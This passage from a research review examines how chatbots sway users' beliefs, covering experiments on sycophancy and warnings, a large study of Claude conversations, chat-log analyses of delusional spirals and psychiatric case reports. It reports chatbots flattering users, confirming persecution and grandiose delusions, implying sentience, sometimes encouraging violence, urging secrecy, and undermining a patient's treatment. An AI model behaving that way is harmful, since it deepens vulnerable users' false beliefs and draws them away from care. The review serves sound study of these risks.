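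The warnings also changed trust very little. If losing one standard deviation of trust made people 0.3 standard deviations less sure that they were right, the largest fall in trust in the experiment, 0.18 standard deviations, would make them only about 0.05 less sure. The experiment was too small to detect that change. There may also have been little influence to remove, since supportive and neutral chatbots had similar effects on beliefs in the studies that compared them. The warning banners look like a poor remedy, but a larger loss of trust might still change people's minds.

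Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations for their result. First, warnings may change what people think of the chatbot when they reflect on it, while its influence may come from making them feel understood and cared for, which no banner reduced. This would fit Chan and Sengupta's finding that flattery still works on people who recognise it as insincere. Second, people may accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that one would mislead them. Third, a warning may make people wrongly believe they understand how the system works, which could make them rely on it more. The experiment didn't test any of these explanations, and the second doesn't easily explain why people trusted their own chatbot less.

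### Warnings when the chatbot disagrees

Warnings worked much better against chatbots that tried to change people's minds. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed either housing policy or one of 15 other political questions with a chatbot. The chatbot argued against the participant's position, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant started near the middle of the scale. Some participants first read a warning that developers and others can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively.

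Without the warning, opinions moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 in the chatbot's direction. The warning cut this movement by 48%. Adding to the warning which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. General trust in generative AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which was not statistically significant.

This looks like the reverse of the flattery warnings, which lowered trust without clearly changing beliefs. But Orchinik and Rand asked about trust in generative AI in general, while the flattery experiment asked about the chatbot people had just used. Participants in the political experiments may have distrusted the chatbot they used without changing their general opinion of AI.

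Ignoring a chatbot also changes a user's belief less when it agreed with her than when it disagreed. Suppose the woman with the lost keys disregards everything the chatbot told her. She goes back to suspecting that she has ADHD if it said she didn't, but if it agreed with her, she keeps her suspicion and loses only the extra confidence it gave her. A warning can therefore undo most of a change of mind, but it can only slightly weaken a belief the user already held. She also doesn't learn about other explanations, such as poor sleep, from the warning.

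### Removing the facts

Rathje and colleagues' political experiments suggested that facts affect opinions more than validation does. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports a similar result when AI tried to correct beliefs. Participants named a conspiracy theory they found convincing, rated how likely it was to be true, and discussed it with a model that argued against it. In the first of two experiments, with 1,290 people, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation or its presentation at a time.

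| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard: the AI argues using evidence | 10.9 |
| The researchers announce that the AI will try to change the person's mind | 9.1 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI gives replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| The AI tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

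In the original 2024 version of this experiment, participants believed they were talking to a neutral AI, so they might have deferred to it because it seemed impartial. Telling participants the AI's aim removed that appearance of neutrality but didn't detectably weaken the effect. Costello and colleagues estimated a probability of at least 97% that half or more of the effect remained.

The version without evidence comes close to testing authority by itself, because the AI still told people that the theory was false. This version changed their beliefs by only 3.8 points. Some of that change may have had nothing to do with the AI's opinion, since people in the second experiment who discussed an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, lowered their ratings by 1.4 points. The version also doesn't isolate authority completely, because without facts to use, the AI told more stories and talked more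 about the harm that conspiracy beliefs do.

Across three experiments with 2,594 people, the AI lowered belief by 2.1 more points for each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Costello and colleagues describe this difference as modest, because the conversations still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average. But the effect would differ by about 8.5 points between someone who answered 2 on the trust scale and someone who answered 6, which isn't trivial. The researchers didn't assign trust at random, so people who trust AI may also have been easier to persuade for other reasons.

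Accepting a chatbot's facts without checking them also takes some trust, but people may trust it only as they would a witness, accepting its facts and drawing their own conclusions. If they trusted it as they would a judge, they would accept its conclusion without needing the facts. Pre-emption requires this second kind of trust, and the version without evidence suggests that this kind of trust had little effect on these beliefs.

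The difference between witnesses and judges may also explain why a warning halved political persuasion while announcing the AI's aim hardly affected conspiracy beliefs. Someone who wants to persuade you can still tell the truth, but Orchinik and Rand warned participants that the information itself might be slanted, which gave them a reason to doubt the facts. The subject also matters, because housing policy has reasonable arguments on both sides and a one-sided selection of them deserves less weight, whereas good evidence against a false conspiracy theory remains good whoever presents it.

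### Decisions made with a sycophantic adviser

These persuasion experiments mostly used chatbots that disagreed with people. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, instead tested whether a chatbot that leans towards the user's view changes decisions. They recruited about 1,500 American adults and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30. In one, participants chose how much of $3 to send to a stranger, knowing that the amount would double but had a 10% chance of being lost. In others, they put a price on a lottery ticket, forecast a company's earnings, or judged a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Most of the tasks could earn them real money.

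Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a little or a lot. They then decided either immediately or after chatting for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The ordinary version of the chatbot, which the researchers designed to resemble ChatGPT, gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it.

People who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after getting this slanted advice, though they should have ended up further apart if they had taken it at face value. Without a chatbot, the average gap between the two groups' decisions was 1.03 standard deviations, and the chatbot reduced it by 0.22, or about a fifth. Both groups moved by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the only increase that came close to being significant was in deciding what to pay for two bags of coffee.

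Part of this convergence is mechanical. Three tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or not, so anyone who switched for any reason moved towards the other group. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with people's stated confidence in each option, the estimated convergence was 0.13 standard deviations.

A more sycophantic version of the chatbot had instructions to help participants feel confident in their leaning. It supported that leaning in 77% of the considerations it raised, compared with 62% for the ordinary version. The gap was 0.03 standard deviations smaller with this chatbot than with no chatbot, which was not a significant difference. The extra sycophancy therefore removed the convergence but didn't push people further apart than they would have been without advice.

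Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap, and only 10% predicted that it would narrow the gap by at least as much as it did. They made these predictions just after a question about how sycophantic the chatbot would be, which may have made them more pessimistic.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. The experiment's ordinary chatbot was more sycophantic than about three quarters of these models, and the exaggerated version was more sycophantic than all of them. The comparison covers only first replies, so it can't show whether some models become more agreeable in a long conversation.

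### Users who expect to be flattered

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence with a model in which users expect flattery and correct for it. Two users have different best guesses about some quantity, with a gap G between them. The AI has useful but imperfect information about it, s. To please the users, it adds a slant, β, in the direction each one leans, so one receives s + β and the other s − β. Each user subtracts the slant she expects, b, and then moves a fraction w of the way from her own guess towards what remains. The gap between the two users changes by

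w × [2(β − b) − G].

The fraction w is larger when users are less sure of their own guesses, when the AI's information is better, and when its slant is more predictable.

With a gap of 1, a w of 0.2 and an expected slant of 0.3, users exactly remove an actual slant of 0.3. Both users then move towards the same information, and the gap shrinks by 0.2. If the AI is more sycophantic than they expect, with a slant of 0.7, the gap shrinks by only 0.04. This resembles what happened with the two chatbots in the experiment. For naive users, who expect no slant, the gap shrinks by 0.08 when the slant is 0.3 and grows by 0.08 when it is 0.7.

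The sophisticated users in this model learn from the AI without deferring to it, since they correct its advice for bias and weigh what remains against their own view. If many real users do the same, a banner about flattery adds little to what they have already taken into account, which would be another reason the banners had weak effects.

The evidence that people make this correction is indirect. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, as the model predicts if experience teaches people to expect flattery. But frequent users may have converged more because they are better at getting useful information from a chatbot. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Noshin and colleagues that found users are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens. People could still discount a chatbot's advice in general, but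 they would find it harder to judge how much if they didn't notice each instance of flattery.

The model's results are also more optimistic than those of Chandra and colleagues' simulation because it assumes that the AI's message always contains all the information the AI has, so the user only has to subtract the slant. A chatbot that invents evidence or leaves some out is much harder to correct for. The AI must also have useful information. If a man asks whether he has a gift for physics and the chatbot has seen none of his work, almost no information is left once he subtracts the flattery, so he should keep his original opinion. If he overestimates how much information the chatbot has and underestimates how much it flatters, it can push him further in the direction he was already leaning.

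### Why other experiments found harm

Some of the disagreement with earlier studies comes from the choice of comparison group. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only their two chatbots, they would have found that the more sycophantic one left opposing groups about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one did, and they might have concluded that sycophantic advice drives people apart. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels had this kind of design, because they compared support only with criticism.

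The choice of comparison group doesn't fully explain why the two studies' results differ. Rathje and colleagues' validating chatbot made opinions on gun control slightly more extreme than a conversation about pets did, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's exaggerated chatbot didn't increase the gap compared with no conversation. People may have held their views on guns for decades, but most of the leanings in the decision tasks were about a minute old. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may reinforce people's choices more strongly where identity is involved.

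Money may matter too. Someone who can win $3 for an accurate forecast has a reason to listen when the chatbot mentions a problem with her estimate, whereas someone asked whether she treated her brother badly gains nothing by admitting it, and it feels better to be in the right. But payment for correct answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because convergence was similar in tasks with and without a correct answer. It was also similar in moral and non-moral tasks, though the moral ones concerned matters such as sharing money with strangers or paying to reduce carbon emissions, and none asked participants to judge how they had treated someone they knew.

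The chatbot also had better information in the decision tasks than it does when a user describes a quarrel. Its opening message described the whole problem, so it could point out a tax bracket or a risk that the participant had missed. In a quarrel, it has only the user's account, so it can honestly add only general advice about how people behave and questions about what the user has left out.

Sycophantic chatbots made people more confident in both Conlon and Schwardmann's decision tasks and Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle. In the decision tasks, some of that confidence was justified, because answers became 0.12 standard deviations more accurate where a correct answer existed. Confidence also rose in tasks with no correct answer, where nobody can say whether it was justified. The puzzle chatbot chose examples to fit each person's guess, while 38% of the considerations the ordinary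 chatbot raised in the decision tasks went against the participant's leaning, so even a sycophantic adviser can be useful if it still mentions the other side.

### Separating authority, information and feeling understood

The best-supported explanation for how a chatbot changes someone's mind is that it supplies information. In the decision tasks, the balance of supporting and opposing arguments predicted people's choices better than how strongly the chatbot agreed with them, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Larger falls in conspiracy beliefs were also associated with factual argument, but not with building rapport or telling stories. These are correlations, but they are consistent with the randomised comparison in which removing the facts removed most of the effect.

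Authority seems to matter mainly because it makes people more willing to believe the facts an AI gives them. Trust in AI made a difference in the conspiracy experiments, where the chatbot supplied evidence. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, labeling a bare opinion about a quarrel as human raised trust in it but didn't make it more persuasive. These results don't rule out deference on questions where people have no firm opinion. Conspiracy believers rated their belief at about 80 out of 100 at the start, and people usually have a view of their own quarrels, so neither group resembles someone who doesn't know whether her symptoms mean anything and is looking for an answer.

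The evidence that feeling understood explains the chatbot's influence is weaker for beliefs than for loyalty to the chatbot. Feeling understood helped explain why people in the three-week study found the affirming chatbot more appealing. In the warning experiment, people felt just as understood and their beliefs stayed much the same, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Costello and colleagues found that a single tailored message, without a conversation to build rapport, had an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that supportive comments made people more receptive to opposing ones. But these two studies concerned claims about the world or practical decisions, and feeling understood could matter more for beliefs about oneself.

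An experiment on people who suspect that they have ADHD could separate these influences. One group would be told only "yes, you probably have it", and another only "no, you probably don't". A third group would receive a list of symptoms and other possible causes, without an opinion. A fourth would receive a warm, attentive reply with no facts or verdict. The first two groups would test for deference, since people who defer should accept the "no" as readily as the "yes". If people became more certain after the warm reply, that would mean being listened to is enough to strengthen the belief.

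## What records of real conversations show

Researchers can't ethically try to give anyone a delusion, and most of their experiments last only minutes. They therefore have to study records of real conversations to find out how often chatbots confirm false beliefs in ordinary use and what happens in the worst cases. These records contain what users and chatbots wrote, but not what users did afterward or what they would have believed without the chatbot.

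### Rating 1.5 million ordinary conversations

Sharma and colleagues, a team from the University of Toronto and Claude's developer, Anthropic, took a random sample of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations. A small model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these and summarised groups of similar conversations.

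The team looked for signs of "disempowerment", which they define as holding false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't authentically one's own, or acting against one's own values. A transcript seldom shows whether any of this happened. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that it sees only snapshots of people's use and cannot directly confirm harm. The main ratings therefore measure "potential", meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions.

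Each scale has four levels. The table gives examples from the instructions for rating "reality distortion potential", which mainly concerns beliefs about facts.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| None | A user fears that headaches mean a brain tumour. The AI says headaches have many causes and recommends seeing a doctor. |
| Mild | A user dislikes loud noises, prefers routines and finds eye contact hard. The AI repeatedly calls these common autistic traits without adding that many other people have them. |
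| Moderate | A user describes distraction, procrastination and forgetfulness. The AI says several times that these are core ADHD symptoms and that the user could well have ADHD. |
| Severe | A user reports messages from their dead mother. The AI confirms that the messages are real and recommends following her financial advice. |

By these standards, the reply telling the woman with the lost keys that her account closely fitted ADHD would probably count as mild or moderate. The study's best-known rates are for severe cases, so they leave out many everyday identity claims. Under the instructions, a conversation also counts as more serious if the user rarely pushes back, so a high rating partly reflects how readily the user accepted what the chatbot said.

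A person checked Opus's ratings by rating 50 conversations on all seven of the study's scales. Opus's rating matched the person's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a lenient standard, because a program that always answered "mild" would meet it on everything except the severe cases.

The check also can't show how many of the severe ratings in ordinary traffic were false alarms. If one conversation in 1,300 is truly severe and the model wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, more than half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. A sample of 50 is far too small to reveal an error that rare. The small screening model also made errors in the other direction. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full ratings would have marked as moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion.

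### How often it happens

Opus rated 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or roughly 1,140, as having severe reality distortion potential. At least 7,200, about one in 200, had moderate or severe potential. If people have 100 million chatbot conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative figure, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential at the same rate.

About 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one, which Sharma and colleagues call "actualised" distortion. Some users said the AI had opened their eyes, and some ended relationships, filed documents or confronted supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. The true rate could be higher, since someone who acts on a belief later may never tell the chatbot. But this rating is less certain than the others because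 the researchers had only a handful of known cases to check it against.

The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion. The figure was about 5% for conversations about health or about society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use. The 8% isn't comparable with the 0.076%, because it includes moderate cases and covers value judgements and actions as well as beliefs. A user who repeatedly asked Claude to write messages to a boyfriend, and sent them unchanged, could count towards the 8% without believing anything false.

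OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.01% of messages contain such signs. The Decoder calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, the first figure would be about 560,000 people. OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false alarms, as tests for rare diseases do, and that the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

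The similarity between OpenAI's 0.07% and the 0.076% for Claude is a coincidence. OpenAI counted people whose messages suggested illness, however ChatGPT replied, whereas Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude confirmed or supplied something false. OpenAI's figure would include a user in a manic episode whom ChatGPT urged to see a doctor, while the Claude figure would include a healthy user whom Claude persuaded of an invented medical theory. OpenAI's estimate also includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure how many people chatbots have made ill.

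### Users who place the AI above themselves

The study's measure closest to epistemic authority is "authority projection", in which a user places the AI's judgement above their own. Its levels depend on what users say about the relationship.

| Level | Typical user |
|---|---|
| None | Treats the AI as a tool or an equal and disagrees freely |
| Mild | Defers on one subject: "you're the expert on this" |
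| Moderate | Regularly puts the AI's judgement first: "you know better than me" |
| Severe | Submits to the AI as a master, parent or god: "I submit to your wisdom completely" |

Severe authority projection appeared in about one conversation in 3,900, according to The Decoder. The study's three other risk factors were more common at that severity: vulnerability such as being in a crisis (one in 300), emotional attachment to the AI (one in 1,200), and dependence on it for daily functioning (one in 2,500).

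The scale counts only deference that users put into words, so these figures don't show how many people treat a chatbot as an authority. The scale doesn't count someone who asks Claude for a decision twenty times and follows every answer, unless they also say its judgement is better than theirs. It also wouldn't count the woman who, after a single reply, told her sister that she had ADHD.

The severe level also includes many conversations that have little to do with knowledge. Summaries describe users who called Claude "Master" or "Daddy" and asked permission to eat or sleep, sometimes as part of a role-play. People can enjoy submitting to someone without thinking that person is well informed. The moderate cases look more like epistemic authority. Users in one group told Claude that it knew best. The summary of that group includes the phrase "you're my neutral point", which people might say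 if they saw the AI as an impartial judge.

Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 conversations with moderate or severe authority projection by the role the user gave Claude. The most common role was expert, mentor or adviser. Owner or master was also fairly common, while fewer users treated Claude as a spiritual being, a parent or a partner. The rating model had mistakenly included many conversations in which users made Claude call *them* "Master".

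Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, signs of actual distortion were more common when users deferred more openly to Claude (authority projection). These signs included acting on a false belief and regretting having sent a message that Claude had drafted. Of the four risk factors, authority projection and emotional attachment had the strongest associations with these signs.

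We would expect this pattern if deference makes people act on what a chatbot tells them, but it could also have other causes. People who write long, revealing messages have more chances to say they trust the AI and to mention what they did next. A manic episode might lead someone both to treat Claude as divine and to make reckless decisions. The same model also rated deference and its apparent results from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could have raised both ratings.

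### Persecution stories and spiritual identities

One group of severe conversations concerned persecution. Users began by suspecting that someone was watching them and brought Claude evidence, such as a technical glitch, a colleague's remark or an oddly timed post on social media. Claude called these events proof, in replies that included "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Over 30 to 50 exchanges, sometimes more, the suspicion grew into a belief in a conspiracy involving relatives, employers or intelligence services. Users asked "am I crazy?" and treated each reassurance as further proof.

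In another group of conversations, users said they were prophets, gods or chosen ones, and Claude replied with phrases such as "YOU ARE" and "THIS IS REAL". Each affirmation became the basis for a larger claim. In a similar group, users who believed they were time travellers or cosmic warriors treated each of Claude's replies as independent confirmation, and often cited answers from other AI systems as well. Chatbots that all tend to agree with their users are not independent sources, so agreement among several of them adds little evidence.

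These cases resemble the spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated. Across all conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the most common cause was sycophantic agreement. The second most common was unwarranted precision, such as giving a percentage chance that an ex-partner would return. Claude seldom made up facts. Most users built on what it told them, few tested it against reality, and most of the conversations became more extreme.

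By contrast, conversations in which users asked for moral verdicts mostly did not escalate. Users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. These conversations may have stayed level because a question about one quarrel leads only to a question about the next, whereas users who believe they are prophets need a mission, and users who believe they are persecuted need to know who is responsible.

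The summaries are a model's descriptions of many transcripts at once, and the phrases in them are illustrations, not users' exact words. While developing the method, Sharma and colleagues noticed that summaries didn't always match the conversations perfectly. The summaries are good evidence that such conversations occur, but weaker evidence about how a typical one develops.

### Approval from users

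To see whether people liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the possible distortion was of beliefs, value judgements or actions. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so the subject of the conversation doesn't seem to explain it. The researchers didn't report separate approval figures for persecution stories or spiritual identities.

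Approval was also above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had done something they regretted. People who send a disastrous message to an ex-partner soon realize their mistake, while people who have become convinced that they are prophets may feel that the conversation went very well. A developer who relied on thumbs-up ratings would therefore learn about the disastrous message but could end up rewarding the AI for encouraging the false belief.

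Users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a reward model like those used to train chatbots. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to invite harmful agreement or advice, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. The selected replies were about as likely to be harmful as replies picked at random, so on these examples the reward model's scores wouldn't have strongly encouraged or discouraged harmful replies.

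Conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated sample over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The increase began near the release of new Claude models but continued gradually for months. It also appeared within the high-risk subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who left ratings may have changed.

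### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined chat logs from 19 people who already believed that a chatbot had harmed them. Some had responded to a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The logs contained 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. Half the conversations had 14 or fewer messages, but the longest had 5,067. The model was GPT-4o in 81% of the cases where the researchers could identify it.

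After reading samples of the logs, the team defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviors, such as expressing romantic interest or dismissing evidence against a belief. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it.

| What the message contained | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or the conversation grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
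| Chatbot sums up what the user said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot says that others admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

Moore and colleagues put the overall rate of sycophancy at more than 70% of chatbot messages in one part of their paper and more than 80% in another. Both figures overstate flattery, because their scheme counts summarizing what the user said as sycophancy. Therapists do this too, and it needn't imply agreement. In more than a third of replies, the chatbot told the user that their idea would make history, which is a much clearer endorsement.

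Gemini also seems to have applied the codes too often. The researchers checked 280 random messages, each against one code. Gemini applied the code in 49 cases, but a majority of human raters did so in only 25. The rates in the table could therefore be well above what people would have found, although Gemini's accuracy varied between codes.

About half of the participants came to believe in a pseudoscientific theory of their own, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half discussed the AI's sentience at length. Chatbots sometimes argued against other sources of information. When one participant brought articles and accounts from acquaintances that cast doubt on the AI's sentience, the chatbot dismissed them. In such a case, the chatbot's agreement adds to the user's confidence and weakens the effect of evidence that might have reduced it.

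Agreement sometimes extended to violence. Users expressed thoughts of harming other people in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence after 16.7% of them. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged or assisted violence, 17% and 33.3%. Even the lower figure is about the same as the rate of discouragement.

Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion, so the fact that all 19 participants had delusions doesn't indicate how often chatbot use leads to them. The study also had no comparison group. GPT-4o might have told contented users just as often that their ideas were historic, and if so, such praise alone couldn't explain why these 19 people came to harm.

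### Replies that preceded longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also measured how long conversations continued after different kinds of messages. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Conversations also continued for longer after the chatbot exaggerated its abilities or attributed grand significance to the user.

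The calculation can't show whether these replies keep people talking, because it compares messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through. At that point, a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages left and a 20-message one has ten. Anything more common in long conversations will therefore seem to prolong them, even if it appears only because the two sides have been talking for days.

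The order of messages helps show who introduces a theme. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. A user who hopes that the AI loves them can therefore receive what looks like a confession. If they already trust the AI to report honestly on its own mind, they may find the confession very persuasive, even though their own message prompted it.

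### Who influences whom

A chatbot that echoes a delusion may have no effect on a person who would have held it anyway. To look for an effect, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed the order of messages from the same 19 people. In its statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later messages more likely to do so. This influence fades by a constant proportion with each turn, so it has a half-life. If more such messages arrive before it has faded, their effects add up.

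The model estimates four kinds of influence. Strength and average push are measured in log-odds. A push of 0.4 multiplies the odds that a message endorses a delusion by about 1.5, and a push of 1.1 multiplies them by about three.

| Influence | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
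| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

When users voiced a delusion, the chatbot tended to take it up at once, but the users' influence faded very quickly. The chatbot's influence on users was weaker at first and lasted longer, though less than a tenth of it remained after three more turns. This influence still mattered over a whole conversation because the chatbot endorsed delusions so often, in 28.6% of its messages compared with 15.3% of the users'.

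The largest average influence came from the chatbot's own earlier messages. A language model processes the preceding conversation each time it replies, so its replies build on claims it has already made. A user may mistake this consistency for a considered opinion when the chatbot is largely repeating an earlier error. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether they avoid endorsing one in the first place. Starting a new conversation might also help, but one of the 19 participants saved a description of the chatbot's supposed personality and pasted it into new conversations to bring that personality back.

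When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on users from their statistical model, the model fitted the messages significantly worse. They caution that this doesn't prove the chatbot changed anyone's mind. One message can help predict the next because both belong to the same discussion. If a user spends an evening discussing telepathy, both sides will produce many delusional messages close together, even if the user's conviction never changes. With 390,000 messages, even a weak connection would be statistically significant. The analysis covers only the chatbot's endorsements, so it can't show whether a correction would have brought users back to reality or made them stop listening.

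## Clinical and press reports of delusional and spiritual spirals

Chat logs seldom show whether a user had slept, taken drugs or been ill before. Psychiatrists' case reports include that history and follow patients after the conversation ends. The reports cover only people who became ill, so they can't show how often chatbot use leads to illness, or whether these people would have stayed well without a chatbot. They are more useful for showing what a chatbot endorsed at each stage, and whether the patient treated it as a judge of truth, a companion or a co-author.

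### A dead brother's digital copy

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD but no history of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. She took an antidepressant and a prescribed stimulant. She had worked with language models and understood how they operate. After losing sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o for everyday questions. She also wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find.

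Over another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about her brother, pressed it to "unlock" information and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". The chatbot warned that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it listed traces he had left online, and said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging that would let her build an AI that sounded like him. As her conviction grew, it told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

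The chatbot couldn't examine Ms. A, so it had no basis for reassuring her about her sanity. She coaxed it towards the answer she wanted, as though it were withholding information, rather than simply deferring to it. Her belief that it was testing her did give it authority over her, but she may have formed that belief because she was already ill.

She recovered on an antipsychotic and went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and used it for a kind of therapy and for advice about a man she liked. By then it ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep while traveling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother.

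Pierre and colleagues conclude from Ms. A's chat logs that ChatGPT clearly helped her first delusions to form. The second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement, which suggests that lost sleep, the stimulant and stopping the antipsychotic could have been enough by then. They also propose that "deification", regarding a chatbot as a superhuman or godlike intelligence, may be a risk factor. They base this mostly on research on people who know little about AI and find it magical. Ms. A, however, knew a good deal about AI and named her chatbot after a servant.

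### A diary and a resistance movement

A Danish case has fewer competing explanations. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a student in his twenties who didn't use drugs and had no personal or family history of mental illness. He was under strain from his master's thesis, a foot injury and illness in his family. About three months before he entered hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. "It felt as though it knew me," he later told the newspaper *Weekendavisen*.

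He made ChatGPT an authority on who he was when he asked it to assess him. He reacted much as Forer's students did, except that ChatGPT could draw on his diary.

He began writing to it more intensively, and over the next weeks it went from assessing his ideas to helping him develop them. He came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, which he and ChatGPT both called "the Herd", and that he could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT linked his thoughts to world events and told him his work was groundbreaking. It also urged him to keep his ideas from people who didn't understand him, which made it less likely that anyone would correct him. He contacted several politicians.

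He kept writing to ChatGPT in hospital, and it kept confirming his beliefs. The staff hadn't realised it played any part. He later said he was still psychotic when he left but knew what to say to get discharged. He never took the antipsychotic he was supposed to take at home, yet three weeks later his delusions had gone. About six months after his discharge, he read an article on AI and delusions and contacted the journalist. The grandiosity of his beliefs became clear only when his psychiatrist read the full chat log. The final diagnosis was a manic episode (a period of abnormally raised mood or energy) with psychotic symptoms.

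The student is certain that none of this would have happened without ChatGPT. Munkholm and Østergaard agree, though they acknowledge that they can't know what would have happened otherwise. The student's certainty is weak evidence because he can't know either, and first manic episodes often occur in early adulthood anyway.

### Mania described as a spiritual awakening

The patient who most clearly used a chatbot as a higher judge was a man in his thirties whose mania followed a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. After taking the drugs, he slept for about five hours in six nights. Shah and Morrin (2026) had the transcript of his conversation with GPT-4o for *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. He had used AI reliably at home and at work for years and had come to regard it as a trustworthy source.

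The conversation began with questions about mushrooms and how they might "unleash" his potential. As his ideas became grander, he asked whether he had "completed life", and ChatGPT told him that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". It gave some cautious advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan, but it also suggested how to brand and promote his revelations.

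Later he asked it to assess his health. When he asked what mania was, it answered that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". By that reasoning, his question was evidence that he was well. When he asked why he was in hospital, it told him that other people could mistake his experience for a mental health crisis. He also asked whether its answers were correct, and it assured him that they were for his situation. He refused the antipsychotic olanzapine, partly because of the chatbot's advice.

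He was therefore trusting ChatGPT over his doctors, but he may not have wanted the drug anyway. A better test of deference would be whether he followed the unwelcome advice about sleep and his job. After he recovered, he gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor.

Shah and Morrin think drugs were the more likely cause of the episode. ChatGPT may still have delayed his treatment. Doctors detained him under mental health law, he accepted olanzapine, and his care plan banned ChatGPT. He improved over two weeks, but he was also sleeping again and no longer taking recreational drugs, so it's unclear how much the ban helped.

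### A confidant during treatment

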